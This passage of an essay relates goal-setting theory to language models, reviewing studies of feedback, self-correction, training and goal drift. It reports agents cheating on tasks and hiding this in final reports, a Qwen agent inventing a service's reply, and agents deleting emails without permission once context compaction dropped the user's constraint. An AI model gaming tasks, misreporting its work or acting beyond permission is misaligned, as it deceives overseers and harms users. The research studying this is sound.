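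Ambiguity explains the final reports less well. Ozer and Nti had two models judge the transcripts: Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the tested models. In 97% of the cheating episodes, both judges found that the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning, and in 34%, that it had called its own approach a hack or cheating. But only 30% of the final reports explained the conflict clearly.

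Agents also misreport their work on other kinds of tasks. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes a Qwen agent that lacked the access key for an online service, made up the service's response, and delivered an analysis as if the call had succeeded. In *K-Bench* (2026), which used real requests from scientists, model judges flagged overclaiming in 31.4% of their assessments. The judges often disagreed. At least one of the three flagged it in 54.4% of runs, but all three did in only 12.9%.

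The sentence that Ozer and Nti added also tests the variance prediction. Under the original instructions, the seven models' cheating rates ranged from 0% to 100%. With the added sentence, all seven rates were zero. For DeepSeek, which had cheated in 65% of episodes, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome fell from 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23, to zero. Gemini's variance was already zero because it had cheated every time. The added sentence was an easy test of specificity, much like the word "exactly" in Locke and colleagues' listing task, because it told the models what to do in the one situation where they had behaved differently.

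## Feedback and the search for better strategies

Feedback lets a goal influence a person's next attempt. Suppose a typist aims for 60 words a minute and a test shows 50. The typist notices the gap and either tries harder or changes method, perhaps by learning to type without looking at the keys. Another test shows whether the gap has narrowed. The cycle continues until the typist reaches the goal, lowers it or gives up.

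Without the test result, the typist has nothing to compare with the goal. In the three small studies that Mento and colleagues pooled, people with specific hard goals did much better with feedback than without it, but Epton and colleagues later found no such benefit. When people get feedback, even a vague hard goal may give them enough to compare it with. In Kuljanin's radar simulation, where everyone saw their scores, people with vague hard goals and people with specific hard goals performed equally well on average.

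### Learning goals and performance goals

In Locke and Latham's theory, goals can lead people to change their strategy, but a specific target can also interfere with this. *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation* (Seijts, Latham and colleagues, 2004) traces this finding to a 1989 experiment by Kanfer and Ackerman that used an air traffic control simulation. Beginners given a specific high target did worse than beginners told to do their best, apparently because they needed their attention for learning the task.

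Winters and Latham found in 1996 that the best kind of goal depends on the task. A performance goal is a result to reach, while a learning goal is a number of strategies to discover. On a task that people had to learn, a hard learning goal led to the best results, followed by "do your best" and then a hard performance goal. On a simple task, the performance goal worked best. Seijts and Latham replicated the result for learning goals in 2001.

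In the 2004 experiment, 170 business students each ran a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds and saw their market share after every round. Deregulation of the industry after the eighth round changed which strategies worked.

| Goal | Average market share | Standard deviation | Students who reached 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 6.7% | 4.2 points | 6 of 59 |
| Reach at least 21% | 6.3% | 3.8 points | 1 of 61 |
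| Find and use at least six strategies | 9.3% | 6.5 points | 8 of 50 |

Students with the learning goal outperformed those with the performance goal by about 0.58 standard deviations. They also requested more market information and spent longer on the simulation, 102 minutes on average compared with 91. Part of their advantage may have come from being told, unlike the other groups, that thinking about strategies improves results and that finding six of them was possible.

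The variance under the learning goal was almost three times that under the performance goal. Much of the extra spread is associated with the higher average, but a search for strategies can also add variation because only some people find a good one. The performance goal produced slightly less spread than "do your best", as the theory predicts, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

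### Three kinds of feedback for a language model

For a language model, "feedback" can mean a test result that arrives during a run, the model's own review of its answer, or a reward during training.

| | What the comparison involves | What changes | What remains after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside feedback | The answer and a test, a correct solution or a user's wishes | The text in the context | Nothing, unless software saves the text |
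| The model's own review | The answer and the model's judgement of it, with no new information | The text in the context | Nothing, unless software saves the text |
| Training | Many answers and a reward for each | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its token scores | The new weights, which affect every later run |

The typist makes the comparison and decides whether to continue. In most experiments with outside feedback, software does both for the model. It runs the tests, adds the result to the context and prompts the model again if the answer failed.

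### How well models use outside feedback

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a model inserted errors into good answers, and two models then tried to improve the answers with or without simulated user feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. With feedback from real conversations, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%. These last results are less certain because the model that judged the fixes agreed only weakly with human annotators (kappa .24, compared with .81 for the inserted errors).

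Models do not always use correct feedback, even over many rounds. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer, and sometimes a full solution, and had it comment on a solving model's wrong answers. The solving model could make up to ten attempts. With this feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 96.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. These scores were 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when the only feedback was that the answer was wrong.

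Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. All the models fell short of what they could have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice tests, they could have found the right answer by crossing off each wrong option, but they often returned to options the feedback had already ruled out. When Jiang and colleagues had a model generate 25 answers and discarded those it had already tried, accuracy improved. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the shortfall may be different in newer models.

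Part of the gain in such experiments comes simply from having more attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of success and software keeps the first success, the chance of succeeding within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

even if the model learns nothing from its failures. *TFRBench* (2026), a test of forecasting systems, reports that success rose from 39.1% with one feedback loop to 88.0% with six, and treats the steady rise as evidence against random guessing. But six independent attempts, each with a 39.1% chance, would succeed at least once 94.9% of the time. Real problems differ in difficulty, which would lower that figure, so the curve alone cannot separate learning from guessing.

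A better comparison gives the model the same number of attempts without feedback. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (Le, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 440 faulty programs from coding contests. The hints began with the symptom of a failure and became more explicit if the model stayed stuck.

| Programs fully repaired | First attempt | Up to ten more turns, no hints | Up to ten more turns, with hints |
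|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 53% | 79% | 95% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 36% | 58% | 91% |

Trying again accounted for about 60% of Gemini's gain and 40% of Qwen's. The hints added the rest.

Retrying with feedback can also work less well than starting fresh. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) describes models searching for "witnesses", examples that expose gaps in a program's formal specification. Independent attempts found one in 59.0% of cases. Repeated attempts in one conversation found one in 49.3% with dummy feedback and only 27.1% with real feedback. The lower rate with real feedback suggests that its content steered the models away from useful examples. This resembles the harm that a performance goal does to beginners, although the experiment does not show what happened inside the models.

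### One, five and ten rounds

*HeuriGym* (2025) tests models on nine optimisation problems, such as scheduling airline crews. The model writes a program, then revises it after receiving error messages and the results on a few example cases. The table shows the share of 218 larger cases for which a model had produced a valid solution by each round.

| Model | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
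| o4-mini (high effort) | 53.2% | 69.7% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 72.9% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2% | 64.2% | 65.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.2% | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 20.6% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Average of all nine models tested | 25.7% | 53.3% | 55.9% |

Nearly all the gain came in the first five rounds. The quality of the solutions may take longer to improve, though the comparison covers only one model and one delivery-routing problem. On a combined scale of validity and quality where 1 is expert level, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.235 with one round, 0.333 with five and 0.420 with ten.

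The models also changed strategy without a learning goal. On a circuit-design problem, o4-mini began with a simple method and moved over several rounds to dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions to smaller subproblems. Generating more candidates did not make up for missing feedback. Three search programs used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate hundreds of solutions without showing it the errors, and solved 48% to 50% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary feedback loop. The search programs also differed in other ways, such as discarding the context between rounds.

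Later attempts can be worse than earlier ones. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) tracked agents that ran repeated experiments on training data. In 23 settings, the agent continued after its best result, and in 18 of those its last attempt scored lower than its best. Software that saves the best attempt can avoid this loss.

### When a model reviews its own answer

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to correct their reasoning when nobody told them whether it was wrong. Newer models can correct themselves on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revisit their answers without outside information. One task was to choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that every condition held. Such a combination is hard to find but easy to check.

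| Model | Logic task, before → after review | Expert-level questions, before → after review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro on the logic task, 2.5 Pro on the questions) | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

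The prompt for the logic task contains an exact standard, so the model can check its answer against that standard instead of relying on its own opinion. In goal-setting theory, a specific goal plays the same role in feedback. On another reasoning test, reviews also helped more on the parts where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of .65). However, the model had more room to reason when it reviewed an answer, and Stav and colleagues did not test whether the same amount of extra reasoning would have helped as much in a first attempt.

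Without such a standard, a model may replace a good answer with a bad one. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied the balance between repairs and damage in 29 open models. If A is the initial accuracy, R the share of wrong answers that a review corrects and H the share of correct answers that it spoils, then

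change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH

Llama 3.1 70B initially answered 89.3% of yes-or-no reading questions correctly. When it reviewed its answers, it corrected 35.0% of the wrong ones and changed 5.4% of the correct ones to wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points because far more of the initial answers were correct than wrong. Reviews lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on these questions, but for 10 of 28 on school maths problems. In a comparison of five review prompts on the reading questions, all five lowered average accuracy, and prompts that pressed the model to switch answers lowered it more than a neutral prompt did.

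### Feedback during training

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. A common method called GRPO has the model answer a question several times, gives each answer a reward, and compares that reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The training software then adjusts the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely. Unlike the typist's score, each answer's score is compared with the scores of the model's other answers, and the prompt does not need to state a goal.

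*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how this training affects a model's accuracy on maths problems and the range of methods it uses to solve them.

| | Qwen2.5-3B, before → after | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 15.2% → 27.8% | 19.1% → 37.1% |
| Correct at least once in 32 attempts | 60.3% → 64.4% | 66.5% → 71.7% |
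| Different approaches in 16 correct solutions | 2.30 → 1.79 | 1.96 → 1.76 |

Training with feedback raised single-attempt accuracy much more than the share of problems a model could solve at least once. This suggests that it mainly made models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. The models also used fewer underlying approaches after training. Versions of the training designed to preserve variety did not prevent this, although some preserved differences in wording or equations.

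### Does feedback make results more alike?

Feedback can make results more or less consistent even if it only allows more attempts. The table shows the variance of a yes-or-no outcome for a model that has the same chance of succeeding on every attempt and stops at the first success.

| Chance per attempt | Success within 1 attempt | Variance | Success within 10 attempts | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
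| 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 40% | 0.24 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 | 89% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

More attempts make results vary more on a very hard task, where they turn consistent failure into occasional success, but less on an easier task, where they make success almost certain.

No published experiment appears to have compared the variance of a model's results with and without feedback over many runs. Le and colleagues come closest, but they compared two kinds of feedback. In one, fixed rules determined which failure each hint covered and how much it revealed, while in the other this was left to the model that wrote the hints. Averaged over eight models, the standard deviation of the final repair rate across three runs was 0.24 percentage points with the rules and 1.46 without them, or about one program versus six out of 440.

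More controlled feedback therefore made the overall results more consistent, much as the theory predicts for more specific goals. But the freer hints led to more repaired programs on average, perhaps because they could reveal more earlier. Three runs give only a rough estimate of each model's variance, and all runs began from the same first repairs, which removed one source of variation.

Run-to-run variation can be large. *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests simulated user feedback on web-development tasks, compared two sets of first attempts made before any feedback. Both used the same model at a temperature of zero, yet 113 of 980 tasks passed in one set and failed in the other. A researcher who compared one run with feedback to one without could easily mistake this noise for an effect of the feedback.

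Feedback did not bring the nine models in HeuriGym closer together. The average share of solved cases more than doubled between the first and tenth rounds, but the standard deviation between models fell only from 15.3 to 14.8 points. The business students did not become more alike with feedback either. Among those told to do their best, the standard deviation of market share grew from 2.1 points after two rounds to 7.5 after thirteen, while the average rose by less than one point. Feedback did not necessarily cause this wider spread, because early differences between companies may have grown over time.

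### Prompts that ask for several strategies

A prompt can give a model a learning goal by asking it to find several strategies. Research that links goal-setting theory with chatbots, such as *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) and *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), concerns goals that chatbots help people set. No published study appears to have compared a model's results on the same task under a learning goal and a performance goal.

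The closest test is by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026). They gave four models 80 competition maths problems, asking for a solution in one prompt and for "MULTIPLE DISTINCT strategies" in the other. The second prompt had an easier standard, since one correct solution among several was enough.

| Model | One solution requested | Several strategies requested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 97.5% |
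| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 86.2% |

Only Claude's change was statistically significant (p = .039), and it would not be significant after correction for four comparisons. Scores this close to 100% left almost no room for improvement. The second prompt also included an instruction to keep each strategy concise, which may have limited the models' working.

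A more basic difference between the request and a learning goal was the lack of feedback. The students could try a strategy, see what happened to their market share, and keep it or drop it, but a model that lists three solutions in one answer gets no results to learn from. Listing several approaches may still help if there is a way to choose between them afterwards. Lee and colleagues found that combining several candidate solutions improved accuracy more when the candidates used different approaches.

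HeuriGym's problems would allow a fairer test. Researchers could tell an agent to do its best, to reach a stated score, or to find and try six different strategies, and give it the same feedback in each case. As in the goal-difficulty experiment, they would need many runs per prompt and a fixed number of attempts per run. Otherwise, an agent told to try six strategies would make at least six attempts, while one given a target score might stop after two.

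## Persistence and commitment without a goal carried between runs

Of the four mechanisms in goal-setting theory, persistence depends most on someone holding the same goal over time. According to Locke and Latham's 2002 review, people who can decide how long to spend on a task work longer when their goal is hard. They may also choose between working fast for a short period and working slowly for a long one. Either way, they have to keep the goal in mind until the work is done.

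### How people take on a goal and keep it

In goal-setting theory, an assigned goal affects performance through the personal goal that someone adopts in response, and through self-efficacy, the person's belief that they can succeed. If a manager asks a salesperson for 20 sales a week, the salesperson may privately aim for 20, for 15 or for nothing in particular. The request may also raise self-efficacy, because it suggests that the manager thinks 20 is possible. Locke and Latham report that people with high self-efficacy set themselves higher goals, are more committed to assigned goals, and respond better to negative feedback.

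Commitment matters most for hard goals, which take more effort and are more likely to end in failure. In *Effect of Goal Acceptance on the Relationship of Goal Difficulty to Performance* (1984), Erez and Zidon found that as goals got harder, performance rose as long as people accepted the goals and fell once they rejected them.

In the 1980s, researchers disagreed about whether people perform better with goals they have helped to set. Latham's experiments found that assigned goals worked as well as jointly set ones, while Miriam Erez's found that they worked worse. The two designed experiments together, with Locke as mediator, and published them as *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (1988). The main cause was how each side had assigned its goals. Erez had tersely told people what to do, while Latham had also explained why. Tersely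 assigned goals led to worse performance than jointly set ones, but giving a reason removed the difference.

Later work suggests that taking part in decisions helps mainly by spreading information. Latham, Winters and Locke found in 1994 that helping to set a goal did not improve performance when the goals were equally difficult, but working out strategies with other people improved performance and raised self-efficacy. So a stated reason may have helped Latham's participants either by making them care more about the goal or by telling them something useful about the task.

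### Can a machine have a goal?

Locke and Latham wrote in their 2002 review that machines "do not have goals of their own", only those of their builders. The remark fits their wider objection to control theory, which explains motivation as a loop like a thermostat's, in which a person measures the gap between the goal and the present state, then acts to close it. They point out that people also create gaps by setting a higher goal once they have reached the last one.

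A prompted model's goal comes partly from its builders, whose training determines how it usually responds to an instruction, and partly from the user, who decides what the instruction is. The goal is still not the model's own in Locke and Latham's sense, which requires someone who wants the outcome.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers a way to talk about goals without settling that question. He argued that people can treat a complex system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals whenever this helps predict what it will do. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Technical Report* to measure whether models keep to their goals, and make no claims about the models' internal states. Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness scores also compare only what models achieve.

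The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Locke and Latham were explaining where motivation comes from, while Dennett was explaining when it is useful to describe something as having a goal. The prediction about variance requires a goal only in Dennett's sense.

Commitment is harder to describe without motivation, but it can be defined by behaviour. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) takes such a definition from a tradition in philosophy and AI that treats an intention as a commitment. Once an agent adopts an intention, it limits what it considers next and does not reconsider the intention without a new reason. Researchers can check whether a model behaves this way without deciding whether it wants anything.

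### Separate runs

Separate runs share only the prompt and the trained weights, so a model that seems to hold a stable personal goal may just be starting each run with the same tendencies.

Self-efficacy has no obvious counterpart in a new run either. People base it largely on what they have achieved, and a model has no such history unless someone puts a true or invented one in the prompt.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do when nobody assigns them a goal. It compares five models with 175 people in a game about an apprentice alchemist. In each round, the player picks one of six potions, then chooses two or four ingredients in order and finds out whether the recipe was right. After some practice, the player has 144 free rounds, followed by a surprise test on every potion. The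 people got no extra reward for learning all the recipes, so trying to learn them was largely their own choice. Each model played 50 separate games, with the record of the game so far in its prompt.

People gradually learned different recipes and then rehearsed them. The average entropy of their choices, a measure of variety, was 1.67 out of a possible 1.79, about the same as choosing evenly among 5.3 potions. Most models varied their goals less. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B tended to find one recipe and keep using it, so they were right more often than people during the game but did worse in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout but much better in a version of the game about acrobatic moves. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, changed potions more often than people did.

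Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern. It practised the recipes in cycles and scored almost perfectly in the test, but its scores varied less from game to game than human scores did from person to person.

Choosing the same potion repeatedly is persistence only in a loose sense. A persistent person keeps working towards something they have not yet achieved, while these models often repeated a recipe that already worked.

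Molinaro and colleagues also found little variation among instances of the same model. Asking some of the models to reason step by step, or to answer as university students would, made little difference. Like Brousse and Radpour's, their comparison does not show how much one person would vary from game to game.

### One long run

Within a run, a goal persists because its text stays in the context. As later text builds up, including the model's own actions, the agent may depart from its original goal, which researchers call goal drift.

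Arike and colleagues measured goal drift in a stock-trading simulation. A system prompt, meaning standing instructions that come before the user's messages, gave the agent a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Emails and news stories then pressed for profit instead, but never directly told the agent to change its goal. The drift score is

drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

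with any negative result counted as zero. An agent that invests 80% of its budget in line with the goal without pressure and 60% under pressure has a score of 0.2.

When the system prompt simply described the goal, four models from 2024 had scores of 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 for an emissions goal. Drift under pressure nearly disappeared when Arike and colleagues added sentences telling the agent that this was its only goal, that it should spend its whole budget on it, and that it should completely ignore the other aim. These sentences sound like an appeal for commitment, but they also specified what to do when the two aims conflicted, so greater specificity is enough to explain the improvement.

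Drift was more common when the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps (more than 90,000 tokens) of seeking profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps.

The distance between the goal and the latest text does not seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking steps with a single token repeated to the same length, drift was much lower in nearly all cases. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that models copy the pattern of behaviour in their context, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random text also cannot use its trading tools, so it receives the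 maximum drift score even though it is not pursuing a rival goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But many drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the goal. For most models, the outcome varied considerably between runs. Recovery was better in a second simulation, where the agent had to rank hospital patients by priority.

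In another experiment, each model continued from its own actions. After the models had sought profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept seeking profit. Copying the actions already in the context would explain this persistence, and also why Qwen had abandoned its assigned goal when it continued from GPT-4o mini's drifted actions. Commitment to the first goal would explain only the persistence. The later steps also included messages with pressure to seek profit, which may have contributed.

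Menon and colleagues came close to testing specificity alone by comparing two system prompts that differed only in whether they explicitly required the agent to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini drifted with the less explicit prompt but consistently kept to the goal with the more explicit one. Most other models drifted about as much or slightly less with the more explicit prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted marginally more. With ten runs per condition, these small differences could easily be due to chance.

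### When software stores the goal

Some tasks are too long for one context. Coding agents handle them with ordinary software that saves a version of the goal and gives it back to the model. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several other agents use the same basic loop. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, and Woolford and Suzuki describe what happens when the context fills up. In outline, the process is as follows:

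1. The program sends the model its standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools.
2. If the model asks to use a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop normally stops when the model replies without asking for a tool.
3. When the context is nearly full, usually at 90–95% of its limit, the program asks the model to summarise the work so far. Pi, an open-source coding agent, asks for the goal, constraints, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context.
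4. The program removes the older history and starts a fresh context with the standing instructions, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Engineers call the last two steps compaction. Programs differ in the message they add afterwards. Pi adds only a notice that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. In the version of Claude Code that Woolford and Suzuki observed in November 2026, the message also includes a warning that the summary may be out of date, the location of the full transcript, and a request that the agent carry on "as if the break never happened". A user can carry instructions into a new session by writing them in a file that the program loads at the start, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for Codex.

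Woolford and Suzuki studied how well a decision survives compaction. In a session with a simulated user, a coding agent was investigating why text copied from a terminal contained stray spaces and line breaks. It decided in its reasoning to intercept the program's own copy function. Compaction removed that reasoning before the agent had written any of the code, and the agent later told the user that the approach was impossible. The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction and changed what the agent received next.

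| What the agent received | Runs that kept to the decision |
|---|---|
| The full history | 15 of 15 |
| All visible messages in order, with a tool for searching the full history | 24 of 35 |
| A shortened digest, with a more limited search tool | 12 of 35 |
| Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |

With the full history, the agent behaved much as the idea of intention as commitment requires. It raised doubts about the plan in six of the 15 runs but resolved them in the plan's favour every time. After compaction, the agent often raised the same doubts without the reasoning that had resolved them. Of the 35 default summaries, 26 stated flatly that the approach could not work, and in some runs the agent said it had confirmed this itself. But these statements had no clear link to the outcome of the run.

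The default summary also made the outcome much less consistent. With the full history, the yes-or-no outcome had no variance. With the default summary, 13 of 35 runs succeeded, so the variance was about 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced the original model, Qwen3.8-27B, none of 20 runs with the default summary kept to the decision, so the variance was zero again.

The researchers chose this case because the original session had lost its direction, so the figures don't show how often compaction has this effect. They also designed the most successful compaction method. To guard against bias, they registered their tests in advance and had copies of Claude Opus score the runs without being told which method each run had used.

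Compaction can preserve the main goal while losing the conditions attached to it. Salle and colleagues tested this on two tasks from ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code. Three rules forbid the agent to copy the original, use the internet or submit work that is not its own. On average, the summary from the first compaction left out about one of the three rules, and about two were missing after ten compactions.

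Salle and colleagues found that the timing of compaction barely affected task scores on their three benchmarks for the two models with large context windows that could be compared. They argue that an agent can recover its goal and progress from the files it has been working on, but not a rule that existed only in the conversation. In records of real coding sessions, instructions about how to work and what to avoid disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can therefore look persistent on a test that scores only the finished program, even after it has lost part of what the user asked for.

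Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that losing such a condition can lead an agent to act without permission. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of those sessions.

The constraint was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37%), compared with two of the 25 in which the constraint survived (8%). When the user repeated the constraint after compaction, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have continued because a summary could also change the task. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five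 ways of asking the agent to continue, so they provide less evidence than 100 unrelated sessions would.

Wang and colleagues then stored users' constraints separately from the summary and added them back after compaction. More than 90% of the constraints survived, compared with an average of 17% for the existing methods they tested. In people, commitment protects a goal from competing concerns, and storing the constraints gave some of the same protection without any change to the model.

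### Does it help to give a model a reason?

In the experiments by Latham and Erez, a stated reason compensated for people having no say in their goal. A reason can also change how a model responds, most obviously by giving it information. If a user adds "because someone will read it aloud to the board" to the instruction "Do not use abbreviations in this summary", the model can infer that it should also avoid tables and footnotes. The reason makes the goal more specific by settling cases that the instruction left open. It could also make the results less consistent if the model draws different conclusions from it in different runs.

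An experiment could separate information from something more like commitment by comparing four versions of the instruction:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction alone | "Do not use abbreviations." |
| Informative reason | "Do not use abbreviations, because someone will read this aloud." |
| Same information, not given as a reason | "Someone will read this aloud. Do not use abbreviations." |
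| Reason with no information about the task | "Do not use abbreviations, because this matters to us." |

Later messages would press the model to break the instruction, as in the stock-trading simulation. If the two versions with information worked equally well and the uninformative reason added nothing, the benefit would come from the information. If the uninformative reason also made the model follow the instruction for longer, that would be closer to commitment in the behavioural sense, but it would not show that the model cared about the goal, because training could have taught it to give more weight to instructions that people describe as important.

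The closest evidence is Belotti and colleagues' experiment with offers of money, which gave models a reason to succeed but no information about how to do so. The offers barely changed accuracy. However, commitment should matter most when something pushes a model towards a different goal, and nothing in those tasks did.
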